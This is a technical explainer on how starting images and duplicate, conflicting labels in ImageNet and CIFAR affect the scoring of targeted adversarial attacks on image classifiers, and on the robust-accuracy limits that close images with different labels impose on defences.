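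In this experiment, an attack succeeds when it reduces the starting distance by a chosen percentage, so a close starting image is not automatically a success. If the required reduction is 50%, an attack that starts at a distance of 15 has to reach 7.5. The drawback is that a run can fail even though its final image is far closer to the attacked image than that of a successful run. In one of Brunner's runs, the distance fell from 152.68 to 55.30 in 500 queries, a cut of 64%. In another, which started much closer, it fell from 29.51 to 14.84, a cut of 49.7%. With a required reduction of 50%, the first run succeeds and the second narrowly fails.

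The percentages also make it harder to judge how visible the changes are unless the distances are given with them. Swaminathan and Akgün tabulate median distances, but only from 100 queries onwards. By then, the slowest attack on one of their networks had a median distance of 92.8, so the median starting distance was presumably at least that large. The median does not show whether a few pairs started much closer.

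The table below compares the starting rules. The third column again assumes that one of the 50 validation pictures of the target class is a close image.

| Source | Starting image | Chance of starting from the close image | Starting distances given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues | Any correctly classified picture of the target class | Depends on the experimenter's choice | None in the results tables |
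| Liu and colleagues | Random picture of the target class | 2% | For nine starting images |
| Brunner | Nearest validation picture with the target label | 100% | For individual examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Random, correctly classified validation picture | 2%, but scored by area | None in the results tables |
| Xu and colleagues | One training picture per target class | Does not apply (training set) | None in the main results table |
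| Swaminathan and Akgün | Sampled, correctly classified validation picture | About 2%, but scored by percentage reduction | None in the results tables |

### Starting images that the attacker makes

An attacker can also make a starting image instead of choosing one. In *Copy and Paste*, Brunner, Diehl and Knoll inserted small parts of target-class pictures into the attacked photograph and used the result as the starting image if the classifier gave it the target label. Most of this image already matched the attacked photograph, so the distance between the two was usually much smaller and the search could concentrate on the inserted part.

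They compared this with the closest-image rule on 1,000 test pairs, using the same attack for both. The median number of queries fell from 5,485 to 1,541, and to 1,028 after they adjusted the attack's settings to suit the new starting images. These counts include the queries used to find a starting image that worked. After 500 queries, the success rate was 29% with the inserted parts and 4% with the closest image. The adjusted settings raised the 29% only to 32%, so nearly all of the early gain came from the starting images.

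Brunner repeated the comparison in the thesis on the 200 pairs that included the four close images. For the attack with all three refinements, the median fell from 3,906 queries to 1,093, a reduction of 72%. At 500 queries, the success rate was 37% with the inserted parts and 5% with the closest image, but at 15,000 queries the rates were 95% and 94%. The effect of the starting rule is therefore almost invisible if only the final success rate is reported.

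A closer starting image can save thousands of queries. For a photograph of a tow truck with the target class "cairn terrier", the closest terrier picture was at a distance of 206.69, and the run that started from it was still at 23.43 after 5,000 queries. Another run started from the tow truck photograph with part of a terrier inserted, which was at 13.75 and so already within the threshold.

The plain Boundary Attack gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Its success rate after 500 queries rose from 0.02 with the closest image to 0.28 (56 of the 200 pairs) with the inserted parts. The plain attack makes little progress in 500 queries, so many of those 56 starting images were probably already within the threshold or just outside it. The thesis does not give the exact number, but even half of them would be seven times as many as the four close images.

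Early successes from these images should not be subtracted like those from close images. They count as part of the attack, even though they came before the search, because the attacker made the images. Each one is still mostly the original photograph, and the classifier responded to a small part of it. In one example, a piece of a garter snake was so well hidden in a photograph of a wombat that Brunner considered the starting image usable as an adversarial example without any search.

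Other cases are more doubtful. One of the starting images in *Copy and Paste* shows a Ford Model T with part of a Tibetan mastiff visibly inserted. A classifier that has to choose one label for this picture has not clearly made a mistake if it chooses the dog. Brunner, Diehl and Knoll write that such a picture should not count as adversarial. Whether an early success of this kind should count therefore depends on what a person can see in the picture, which the L2 distance does not measure.

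The three researchers conclude that benchmarks for these attacks seem to be reaching their limits, and that better scores might not make the attacks more useful in the real world. They call for a better definition of "adversarial" and for measures based on human perception rather than L2 and L-infinity. They also suggest testing whether a classifier can identify several objects in a picture, or looking at several of its highest-ranked labels instead of only the first.

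Checking more labels would help with the picture of the car and the dog, because a classifier that listed both would be correct. It would help little with close images. An unaltered photograph of a lion contains only the lion, so the labels would correctly omit the attacked object, and the photograph could still pass as a successful attack. A measure based on human perception is more likely to exclude it, because a person can see that it is a different picture.

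## Copied images under different labels in ImageNet

ImageNet contains several thousand images that are exact copies of another image in the dataset, and almost all of them have a different label from their copy. Hardly any of the known copies could make an attack succeed at its first query if used as the starting image. An exact copy labeled as the target class is at distance zero from the attacked image, but a classifier gives identical pixels the same label, so it cannot assign the copy to the target class and the attacked image to another. A classifier can give a resized or retouched copy a different label, but researchers have found few such copies under two labels in ImageNet.

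### Exact copies

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) give the fullest count in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They used a neural network called DINOv2 to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. For each image, they looked up the five nearest embeddings and kept those within a set distance as candidates. They then counted an image and a candidate as exact duplicates only if every pixel matched.

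Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of copied images in the validation set, and the two images in a pair always had different labels. They also found that 797 validation images had an exact copy in the training set, always under a different label. Within the training set, 5,836 images had copies, in groups of two to four. They write that 5,724 of these groups had conflicting labels, but 5,836 images can form at most 2,918 groups, so the figure presumably counts images. If so, 98% of the copied training images belong to a group with conflicting labels.

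Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had already found the same 797 validation images using a different network's embeddings. Of these, 34 appear twice in the training set, so 831 training images are pixel-for-pixel identical to a validation image. None of the 831 has the same label as its validation copy. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates within each class but didn't check for them between classes.

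This matters for attacks because, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the makers apparently looked for near-duplicates only by L2 distance, the same measure that Brunner's success threshold uses. Such a search across all classes could have removed many close images along with the copies, but within a class it removes only pairs that a targeted attack never uses, because the target class always differs from the attacked image's own.

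Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) report a third, slightly different count in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*. They compared embeddings from the network CLIP and treated two images as identical if their similarity was at least 0.98 out of 1. They found 789 validation images with an identical training image, 778 under a different label and 11 under the same one. The 11 are probably very similar images whose pixels differ somewhere. The method also missed at least 19 of the 797 exact copies, perhaps because fast searches through large collections are often approximate.

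| Images compared | Exact duplicates | Labels of exact duplicates | Near-duplicates after manual review | Labels of near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation with validation | 29 pairs | Always different | 26 groups, 69 images | Same within each group |
| Validation with training | 797 validation images, 831 training images | Always different | 269 validation images, 400 training images | Mostly the same |
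| Training with training | 5,836 images | Nearly always different | No count | No count |
| Test with test | 89 pairs | Not public | No count | No count |

The counts in the table are from Kisel and colleagues, except for the 831 training images.

### Crops, edits and second shots

Kisel and colleagues sorted the near-duplicates by hand into altered versions of one image (such as crops, mirror images, blurred copies and copies with added text) and photographs of the same object from slightly different angles. All 26 groups in the validation set had consistent labels. Most of the matches between the validation and training sets did too, such as two views of one dam, both labelled "dam". One exception is a validation image labelled "computer mouse" whose altered copy in the training set is labelled "mousetrap".

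Near-duplicates that share a label can be very common in a class without affecting targeted attacks. In the validation set's "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires, but none is a picture of another target class.

Vasudevan and colleagues give examples that could matter more. One validation image, labelled "Australian terrier", shows two dogs playing. Its ten nearest training images all show the same two dogs, each under one of two labels, and some are copies of each other. The training set may contain more images of these dogs, because the researchers looked up only ten neighbours. Another validation image, labelled "loudspeaker", shows a stack of audio equipment. Eight of its ten nearest training images show the same equipment, and the ones printed in the paper are labelled "CD player" and "cassette player".

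They often found such cases but could not estimate how common these are. Two shots from one photo session can look quite different, so a search that keeps only very similar embeddings will miss many such pairs.

Other estimates vary with the method. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports 890 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set, which probably include the exact copies. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic method with cautious settings to estimate 36 near-duplicates within the validation set, fewer than Kisel and colleagues found there.

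For targeted attacks, the most useful number is how many near-duplicates have a different label, and the results of Ramos and colleagues allow an estimate. They called two images near-identical if their similarity was between 0.95 and 0.98, which applied to 1.78% of the validation set, or about 890 images. Their breakdown by label covers 1,680 images, so it evidently includes the 789 identical ones as well. Of the 1,680, 868 have a different label in the training set. Subtracting the 778 identical images with a different label leaves

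868 − 778 = 90

near-identical images with a different label, about one in ten of the near-identical total.

The figure of 90 is rough. When Ramos and colleagues tested images they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, a similarity limit of 0.95 detected only 16% of them, so the true number could be much higher. Some of the 90 may also be different pictures that look alike. The method made up to two false matches per ten million comparisons in the test, and comparing the validation set with the training set takes about 64 billion comparisons.

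### How one photograph gets two labels

ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures for each class from the web. They showed paid workers a picture and the definition of one class, and asked whether the picture contained that object. Kisel and colleagues point out that the workers saw no alternative labels. If the same photograph turned up for two classes, two workers could each correctly answer yes.

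A photograph can end up in ImageNet under different labels because it contains several objects. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) found a picture in the training set under both "red wine" and "corkscrew", and it shows both objects. They were looking for images that a network has to memorise because no general rule would give the right label. For each training image, they measured how sharply the network's error changes when the image changes slightly. Of the 100 images with the highest values, 45 were duplicates with conflicting labels.

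Pictures with more than one correct label are common even without copies. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that they make up about 16% of the validation set, and Kisel and colleagues estimate 15% to 21%. In an extreme case, a picture labelled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk.

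The classes can also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass" because it took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the people who collected and checked the pictures did not preserve that distinction, and both classes now show sunglasses. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes such classes as essentially duplicates.

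Vasudevan and colleagues also treat "notebook" and "laptop" as the same class, as well as "monitor" and "screen", "missile" and "projectile missile", and the two swimsuit classes called "maillot". In other cases, one class contains another, so every coffee mug is also a cup and every Siberian husky is also an Eskimo dog. Kisel and colleagues use a broader definition that includes objects that usually appear together, and identify 151 problematic classes in 48 groups.

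Some of the conflicting labels are wrong. Experts had already listed all the labels they considered correct for 320 of the copied validation images, which have 331 copies in the training set. Vasudevan and colleagues checked the training labels against those lists and found that 219 of the 331, or 66%, were correct. The rest include mistaken labels and perhaps some correct ones that the experts overlooked. Labeling many of the copied images requires hard distinctions, such as between two similar dog breeds.

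### Which copies could end an attack at the first query

For a duplicate to serve as a close image and give an attack a success without any search, four conditions have to hold:

1. ImageNet lists the duplicate under the target class.
2. The classifier gives it that label.
3. It lies within the success threshold of the attacked image.
4. It is in the collection that the attacker searches for starting images.

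Exact copies under different labels easily meet the third condition but can't meet the second. Suppose that ImageNet lists the same picture as "loudspeaker" in the validation set and "CD player" in the training set, and an experimenter attacks the validation image with "CD player" as the target. The classifier gives both copies the same label. If that label is "loudspeaker", the training copy can't be a starting image. If it is "CD player", the validation image already has the target label, so no attack is needed.

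The second case causes trouble only if the experimenter doesn't check that the classifier labels the image correctly before attacking it. Without that check, the unmodified image counts as a successful attack at a distance of zero. The check would remove most of the copied images. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, the network ResNet-50 gave the validation label to only 29% of the 778 identical images with conflicting labels, compared with 80% of the whole validation set.

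Accuracy on the copied validation images is low partly because the network learned a different label for the same images in training. When Vasudevan and colleagues deleted the 831 copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on these images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. It was still low because many of the images are ambiguous.

Near-duplicates can meet the second condition, because a small difference in pixels allows a difference in labels. ResNet-50 gave the validation label to 269 of the 868 images with conflicting labels. Of those 269, 227 were among the 778 identical images, which leaves about 42 of the roughly 90 near-identical ones. An experimenter could attack these 42 as correctly classified images. The network had trained on the matching images under their other labels, so it probably assigns those labels to many of them.

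Whether they also meet the third condition is unknown, because none of these studies gives pixel distances for the near-duplicates. The kind of alteration makes a large difference. At Brunner's threshold of 25.89 for images of 299 by 299 pixels:

- A resized copy could easily pass, because the experimenter scales every image to the same size before the attack and only some fine detail differs.
- A brighter copy passes if every colour value has risen by no more than 0.05.
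- A copy with white text on a black area fails once the text covers more than about 223 pixels.
- A mirror image, a noticeable crop or a second shot from another angle will usually fail, because the edges no longer line up.

Most of the dog and loudspeaker pictures that Vasudevan and colleagues describe are probably in the last group, so they are not close images.

The fourth condition depends on the collection. Brunner searched only the validation set, and every duplicate recorded there fails at least one of the other conditions. The 29 exact pairs fail the second condition, and the 26 groups of near-duplicates fail the first because the images in each group share a label.

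The first condition did not strictly apply, because Brunner accepted any picture that the classifier labelled as the target class, whatever its ImageNet label. If the classifier mislabelled one of two near-duplicates as the target class, that image could have been a starting image for an attack on the other. But only 69 validation images belong to these groups, so this is very unlikely to explain any of Brunner's four successes at the first query.

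The counts therefore fit the earlier inference that the four close images were plain pictures, not copies, but they don't prove it, because the searches could have missed near-duplicates. They also don't measure how many plain pictures are close to one another. An embedding search finds images with similar content, so it may never pair a pale nail with a pale safety pin, and if it did, a reviewer would not count them as duplicates.

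An attacker can find far more copies by searching the training set, which is much larger than the validation set. It contains exact copies of 797 validation images, whereas only 58 have an exact copy within the validation set. Exact copies still fail the second condition, but the larger set should also contain more near-duplicates with conflicting labels, including the 90 or so estimated above.

### Random targets and similar targets

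A target class chosen at random, as in Brunner's experiment, will rarely be the one that contains a copy, even if the attacker searches the training set. If 90 of the 50,000 validation images have a near-identical training image under one other label, and all 90 meet the remaining conditions, the expected number of such copies in 1,000 random pairs of validation image and target class is about 0.002.

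Some experimenters might instead choose a target similar to the attacked image's own class, for example to test whether a classifier can keep two dog breeds apart. Copies under two labels usually belong to similar classes, so this makes a match much more likely. If the experimenter draws the target from the ten most similar classes, and the copy's class is always one of them, the expected number rises to

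1,000 × 90/50,000 × 1/10 = 0.18.

If the target is always the class that holds the copy, the expected number rises to 1.8, or 0.18% of the test pairs. That is still less than a tenth of the 2% in Brunner's experiment, but the true number of near-duplicates could be well above 90.

Target classes similar to the original class cause a larger problem, even without copied images. If the attacked image belongs to "sunglass" and the target is "sunglasses", the target label is already correct, so an attack that produces it has not fooled the classifier. The list of overlapping classes by Vasudevan and colleagues contains 29 pairs of original and target classes in which the target would be correct for any properly labelled image of the original class. With 999,000 possible pairs, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 0.03 of these on average.

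The 29 combinations involve 21 different original classes. An experimenter who attacked one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, always choosing the most similar class as the target, could therefore include up to 21 of these combinations, or 2.1% of the attacks. The true share could be higher, since the list leaves out pictures that show several objects. The Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, which wrote *Flaws of ImageNet*, is preparing new labels for the whole validation set, according to its project page, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*. The new labels are meant to cover ambiguous classes and pictures with several correct labels, which would let experimenters check whether a target is already correct for a given image.

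## The search for near-duplicates in CIFAR

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets contain hundreds of near-duplicates of images in their own training sets. Unlike ImageNet's exact copies, most of these probably have the same label as the original. Same-label copies make classifiers look more accurate, but a targeted attack can't start from them because they never belong to the target class. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) describes the most detailed search for these near-duplicates.

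### How Barz and Denzler searched

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both datasets come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into image search engines. A search for identical pixels would miss the near-duplicates in CIFAR.

Barz and Denzler therefore compared embeddings instead of pixels. They trained a small neural network to classify the training images, took each image's embedding from a late layer, and scaled it to length 1 so that the distance between two embeddings depends only on the angle between them. They trained the network on many altered versions of each picture, which should make its embeddings less sensitive to the kinds of differences found between copies.

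For each test image, they retrieved the training image with the nearest features. One person then went through the pairs in order of distance, looking at both pictures and a third that showed their pixel differences, and put each pair in one of four categories:

- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both pictures come from the same camera shot, but one may be shifted, rescaled or recoloured.
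- **Very similar:** the contents differ, but a viewer notices only at second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

The search ended once 20 pairs in a row were "different". Barz and Denzler also looked for copies within the test set, but not within the training set, because copies there don't affect comparisons between classifiers. They use "duplicate" for any of the first three categories, and the counts below include all three.

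### How many copies there are

Barz and Denzler found that 891 test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set and 104 had duplicates within the test set, together about 10% of the test set. In CIFAR-10 they found 286 and 39, or 3.25%. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. The CIFAR-100 class with the most duplicates was "cockroach", with 33 for 100 test images. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates partly because its classes are narrower, since 5,000 different pictures of birds are easier to find than 500 of maple trees.

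Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had earlier found far more near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, they counted about 800 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. They inspected the ten nearest training images by L2 distance and the ten nearest by structural similarity, and treated two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose.

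Barz and Denzler may have missed some copies because they checked only one neighbour. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) gives this as a possible reason why many near-duplicates remain in their cleaned version of CIFAR-10. A 2025 poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Watertight Data Splits*, combines several similarity measures and reports at least 192 more duplicated test images in the cleaned CIFAR-10 and 32 more in the cleaned CIFAR-100.

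| Search | How it compared images | CIFAR-10 test images with a copy in the training set | CIFAR-100 test images with a copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Ten nearest by L2, ten by structural similarity | About 800 | Not searched |
| Barz and Denzler | One nearest by network features | 286 | 891 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Several similarity measures | 482, including the 286 | At least 923, including the 891 |

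The poster appears to be the only audit of CIFAR's duplicates from 2025 or 2026. It lists a further cleaned version, "ciFAIRer", as coming soon. A more recent audit, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), covers wrong labels in relabelled versions of CIFAR, not duplicates.

### The replacement test sets

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates they had found with other pictures from Tiny Images and named the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing training and test sets and accepted it only if it duplicated none of them. They left the training sets unchanged, so existing classifiers can be tested on ciFAIR without retraining.

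They then trained six types of network and tested each on the old and new test sets. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking hardly changed, with two networks whose error rates had differed by 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 swapping places.

Not all of the rise is due to the copies. One of the networks, ResNet-110, misclassified 5.26% of the original CIFAR-10 test set, or 526 images, but none of the 286 that had copies in the training set. Without those 286, its error rate would be

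526 / 9,714 ≈ 5.41%.

On ciFAIR-10 the network's error rate was 5.77%, or 577 images. At least 51 of these errors must therefore be on the replacement images. There are at most 325 replacements, so the network misclassified at least 16% of them. Recht and colleagues found a similar rate, 14.8%, for a ResNet-110 on a new test set they collected from Tiny Images. The replacements seem to be harder than ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and this accounts for most of the rise in error. By the same calculation, the loss of the easy copies accounts for about 2.3 of ResNet-110's 3.2 extra percentage points of error on CIFAR-100.

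### Do the copies have the same label?

Barz and Denzler don't say whether the two images in a pair share a label, but the error rates they report suggest that most pairs do. A network that has memorised a training image will probably give a copy of it the same label, which counts as an error if the test set labels the copy differently. ResNet-110 made no errors on CIFAR-10's copied test images and misclassified 2.9% of CIFAR-100's (about 26 of 891), compared with 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set. By contrast, a similar network gave the expected label to only 29% of ImageNet's identical images with conflicting labels.

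Most of CIFAR's duplicates therefore probably share a label. A few pairs with conflicting labels could still exist among the test images that a network classifies correctly, because a network can memorise one label for the training image and give a slightly different copy another. Those are the pairs that could matter to an attack. The Computer Vision Group Jena, to which Barz and Denzler belong, publishes lists of the duplicates, so anyone could look for them.

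CIFAR-100's training set certainly contains conflicting copies. Garg and colleagues found them with the method they also used on ImageNet, which measures the curvature of the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives little probability to the label in the dataset. Its gradient g(x) lists how fast the loss changes with each colour value of a picture x. The researchers nudged every value up or down at random by a thousandth of the full range and measured how much the gradient changed:

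curvature of x = average of ‖g(x + 0.001v) − g(x)‖²,

where v is a random list of +1s and −1s. They averaged over ten such lists and over all the rounds of training. Up to a constant factor, the result estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, so it is large wherever the loss bends sharply in any direction.

Two nearly identical pictures with different labels cause such a bend, because the network's output has to change over a very short distance. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels. In one pair, the same picture is labeled both "girl" and "baby".

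The method misses copies that share a label, since these create no conflict. It also misses most copies with conflicting labels if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising. Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures have high curvature too, so someone still has to check the high-curvature images by eye. When Garg and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-100's training images, a mislabelled image had a higher curvature than a correctly labelled one about 91% of the time. With 10% mislabelled, this fell to 84%. The method only ranks images, so the total number of conflicting copies remains unknown.

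The blog post *The worst kind of duplicate* (2023) suggests that it would be enough to find copies by image hashing, a simpler method, and then compare their labels. Hashing turns each picture into a short code that similar pictures share. This would give a count of the conflicting copies that hashing can detect. Barz and Denzler's features may be less suitable because they come from a network trained to separate the classes, which may make copies with different labels look less similar. Retrieving only the nearest neighbour can also miss a conflicting copy when a copy with the same label is closer.

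### What carries over to attacks

The 36 training images suggest roughly how many conflicting copies a targeted attack on CIFAR-100 might meet. Suppose they form 18 pairs, and that CIFAR-100's makers divided its 60,000 images between training and test at random. A pair then has a 25/36 chance of falling entirely in the training set and a 10/36 chance of being split between the two sets. The expected number of split pairs is

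18 × 10/25 ≈ 7.

If an experimenter attacks 1,000 random test images with random targets, and searches the training set for starting images, the expected number of conflicting copies under the target class is

1,000 × 7/10,000 × 1/99 ≈ 0.007.

The true number of pairs could be much larger, since the 36 images come only from the top 60. But even 70 split pairs would give an expected number of only 0.07. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong targets, so each conflicting pair there would be 11 times as likely to come up.

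Such a copy also has to be within the success threshold. In *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), researchers removed copies of CIFAR test images from Tiny Images. Most pictures within an L2 distance of 3.0 of a test image were copies, but the researchers found near-duplicates farther away and had to use other measures to check candidates up to 7.84 away. The rule behind Brunner's threshold gives 2.77 for images of this size, so it would include some copies and exclude others.

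Plain pictures, the more likely explanation for Brunner's four close images, could be a greater risk in CIFAR-10 than in ImageNet. An attacker looking for the nearest picture of the target class has 1,000 candidates in CIFAR-10's test set, compared with 50 in ImageNet's validation set. At the usual L-infinity limits, though, CIFAR-10 seems safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared every test image with the training images of other classes and found that even the closest pair had an L-infinity distance of 0.220. The minimum between training images of different classes was 0.212. Attackers typically allow 0.031, so no training image could serve as a close image.

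This doesn't settle the question for L2, because two pictures could differ by 0.22 on 158 of their 3,072 colour values, match on the rest, and still be within 2.77 of each other. Yang and colleagues didn't compare test images with one another, and they left out CIFAR-100.

Copies that share a label can still distort the evaluation of defences. Yang and colleagues found that three methods for training robust networks protect training images much better than test images. A test image that nearly repeats a training image may enjoy some of the same protection. Suppose a network resists attacks on 90% of its training images and 50% of genuinely new ones. If 3.25% of the test images behave like training images, its measured score becomes

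0.0325 × 90% + 0.9675 × 50% = 51.3%.

Although the percentages for the network are invented, copies clearly make attacks look weaker, and close images make them look stronger. Testing on ciFAIR would remove much of the bias from copies but little of the bias from close images, because Barz and Denzler did not look for unrelated pictures that are close in pixel distance.

No published evaluation of an attack or a defence appears to use ciFAIR. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (2025) studies robust training on CIFAR-10, but with copies that the researchers added to the training set. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses ciFAIR-100, but to test systems that decide when to hand a case to a human. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that discouraging a network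 from memorising its training images reduced its accuracy less on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100, where memorisation helps the network classify the copies.

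## What two close images with different labels imply for any classifier

Close images with different labels also limit the score that a defence can reach. A defence is any way of training or altering a classifier so that attacks on it fail. It is usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label to the image and to every picture within a fixed distance e of it. If two test images with different labels are close enough, no classifier can succeed on both.

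### The two limits

Suppose that image x shows a nail, image y shows a safety pin, and each has the correct label.

If the nail x and the safety pin y are at most e apart, a classifier that labels both correctly gives the label "safety pin" to a picture within e of the nail, so it is not robust around the nail. By the same reasoning, it is not robust around the safety pin either. It can be robust around one of the images only if it mislabels the other.

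If the distance is more than e but at most 2e, neither image lies within e of the other, but their midpoint m = (x + y)/2 lies within e of both:

‖m − x‖ = ‖m − y‖ = ½‖x − y‖ ≤ e.

The classifier has to label m "nail" to succeed on x and "safety pin" to succeed on y. It returns only one label per picture, so it fails on at least one of the two, although it can still label x and y themselves correctly. The argument works for both L2 and L-infinity.

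The close images in Brunner's targeted attacks belong to the first case. Any classifier that recognises the close image gives the target label to a picture within the threshold, so the attack succeeds whatever the defence. An image between e and 2e away does not guarantee this. The classifier can protect the attacked image by leaving the other one vulnerable, and an experimenter who attacks only the protected image will not detect that vulnerability.

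### From pairs to a ceiling

A test set of 1,000 images might contain five conflicting pairs, each within 2e, with no image in more than one pair. Every classifier then fails on at least one image per pair, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 99.5%. If all five pairs are within e, a classifier that labels all ten images correctly is not robust on any of them, and its robust accuracy is at most 99.0%. A classifier could reach 99.5% only by mislabelling one image in each pair.

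The ceiling depends on the smallest number of images that a classifier must fail on to settle every conflict, so counting the conflicting pairs is not enough to determine it. Suppose one very plain image conflicts with five others that do not conflict among themselves. There are again five pairs, but the classifier can fail on only the plain image and succeed on the rest, so the ceiling is 99.9%.

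The ceiling depends only on the images, their labels and e, so anyone can calculate it before a classifier exists, and it is the same for every defence tested on those images. In the first example, a defence that scores 99.5% has reached the ceiling, and its designers have no weakness left to fix. If a defence scores above the ceiling under an attack, the attack has missed an adversarial example for at least one image.

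Exact copies with different labels lower the maximum possible accuracy even when e is zero. The 29 such pairs in ImageNet's validation set limit every classifier to 49,971 correct answers in 50,000, or 99.94%.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues proved a converse to the second limit. If all images with different labels are at least 2e apart, a classifier exists that is accurate and robust at radius e. It gives each input the label of the nearest labelled image. An input within e of a labelled image x is at least 2e − e = e from every image with a different label, so the classifier gives it x's label, apart from ties at exactly e.

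To check whether real datasets meet this condition, they repeated the earlier L-infinity comparison between CIFAR-10 classes on three more datasets. SVHN, in the table below, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius e | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First distance divided by 2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
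| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets pass, but two of them pass only because Yang and colleagues excluded some training images. In SVHN they dropped three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of one picture, one labelled "1" and the other "5", and the third was clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet they dropped three pictures that each appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the copies left in, the smallest distance between images with different labels would be zero in both datasets.

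These exclusions are reasonable for a study of whether robust classifiers can exist, but they remove images that an audit of a test set should count.

Restricted ImageNet is also much easier than the full dataset. It has nine classes with about 28,600 training images each, so a typical class must combine more than 20 of ImageNet's original classes. If copies of an image were labeled as two different dog breeds, their labels no longer conflict when both breeds become "dog". When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labeled images fell to 0.000, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. The dataset therefore still contains copies, but nearly all copies of the same image share a label.

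A network of ordinary design, trained on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, was correct under attack on 99.99% of them, so such designs can represent a robust solution. Networks that had not seen the test images reached about 50% at best. Close images with different labels cannot explain that gap, which arises because robustness carries over poorly to new images.

A robust classifier can exist when images with different labels are far enough apart, but it may still be hard to train. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that in Restricted ImageNet, only 78.85% of test images have the same label as their nearest training image. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) finds that classifiers trained on altered versions of MNIST differ in robustness even though the distances between classes are the same.

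### Minimum error as a matching problem

When a dataset has many conflicts, someone has to work out how many images a classifier must give up. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solved this for two classes. They call two images from different classes "adversarially indistinguishable" if an attacker can turn both into the same picture, which for these distances means that they are within 2e of each other. With k images per class, the method has three steps:

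1. Calculate the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
2. Mark each pair within 2e as a conflict.
3. Find the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice.

If that set has M pairs, the lowest possible error is M/(2k). Any classifier must err on at least one image in each pair, and a classic theorem on matchings guarantees that excluding M well-chosen images leaves no conflicts. For example, with 2,000 images per class and 100 matched pairs, no classifier can have an error below 100/4,000, or 2.5%. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, extends the result from finite datasets to probability distributions.

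Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. In L-infinity, the minimum error was almost always zero. For CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to a limit of 0.2, whereas defences had worked only up to 0.1. At a limit of 0.5, the minimum error jumps to 50% on any dataset, because an attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey image.

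Under the L2 norm, the minimum error rises gradually with the perturbation limit. Robust training of real networks stopped converging well before this minimum became the main obstacle, at limits above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from the geometry of the classes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a bound with one component due to the limited number of training examples and another due to the attacker.

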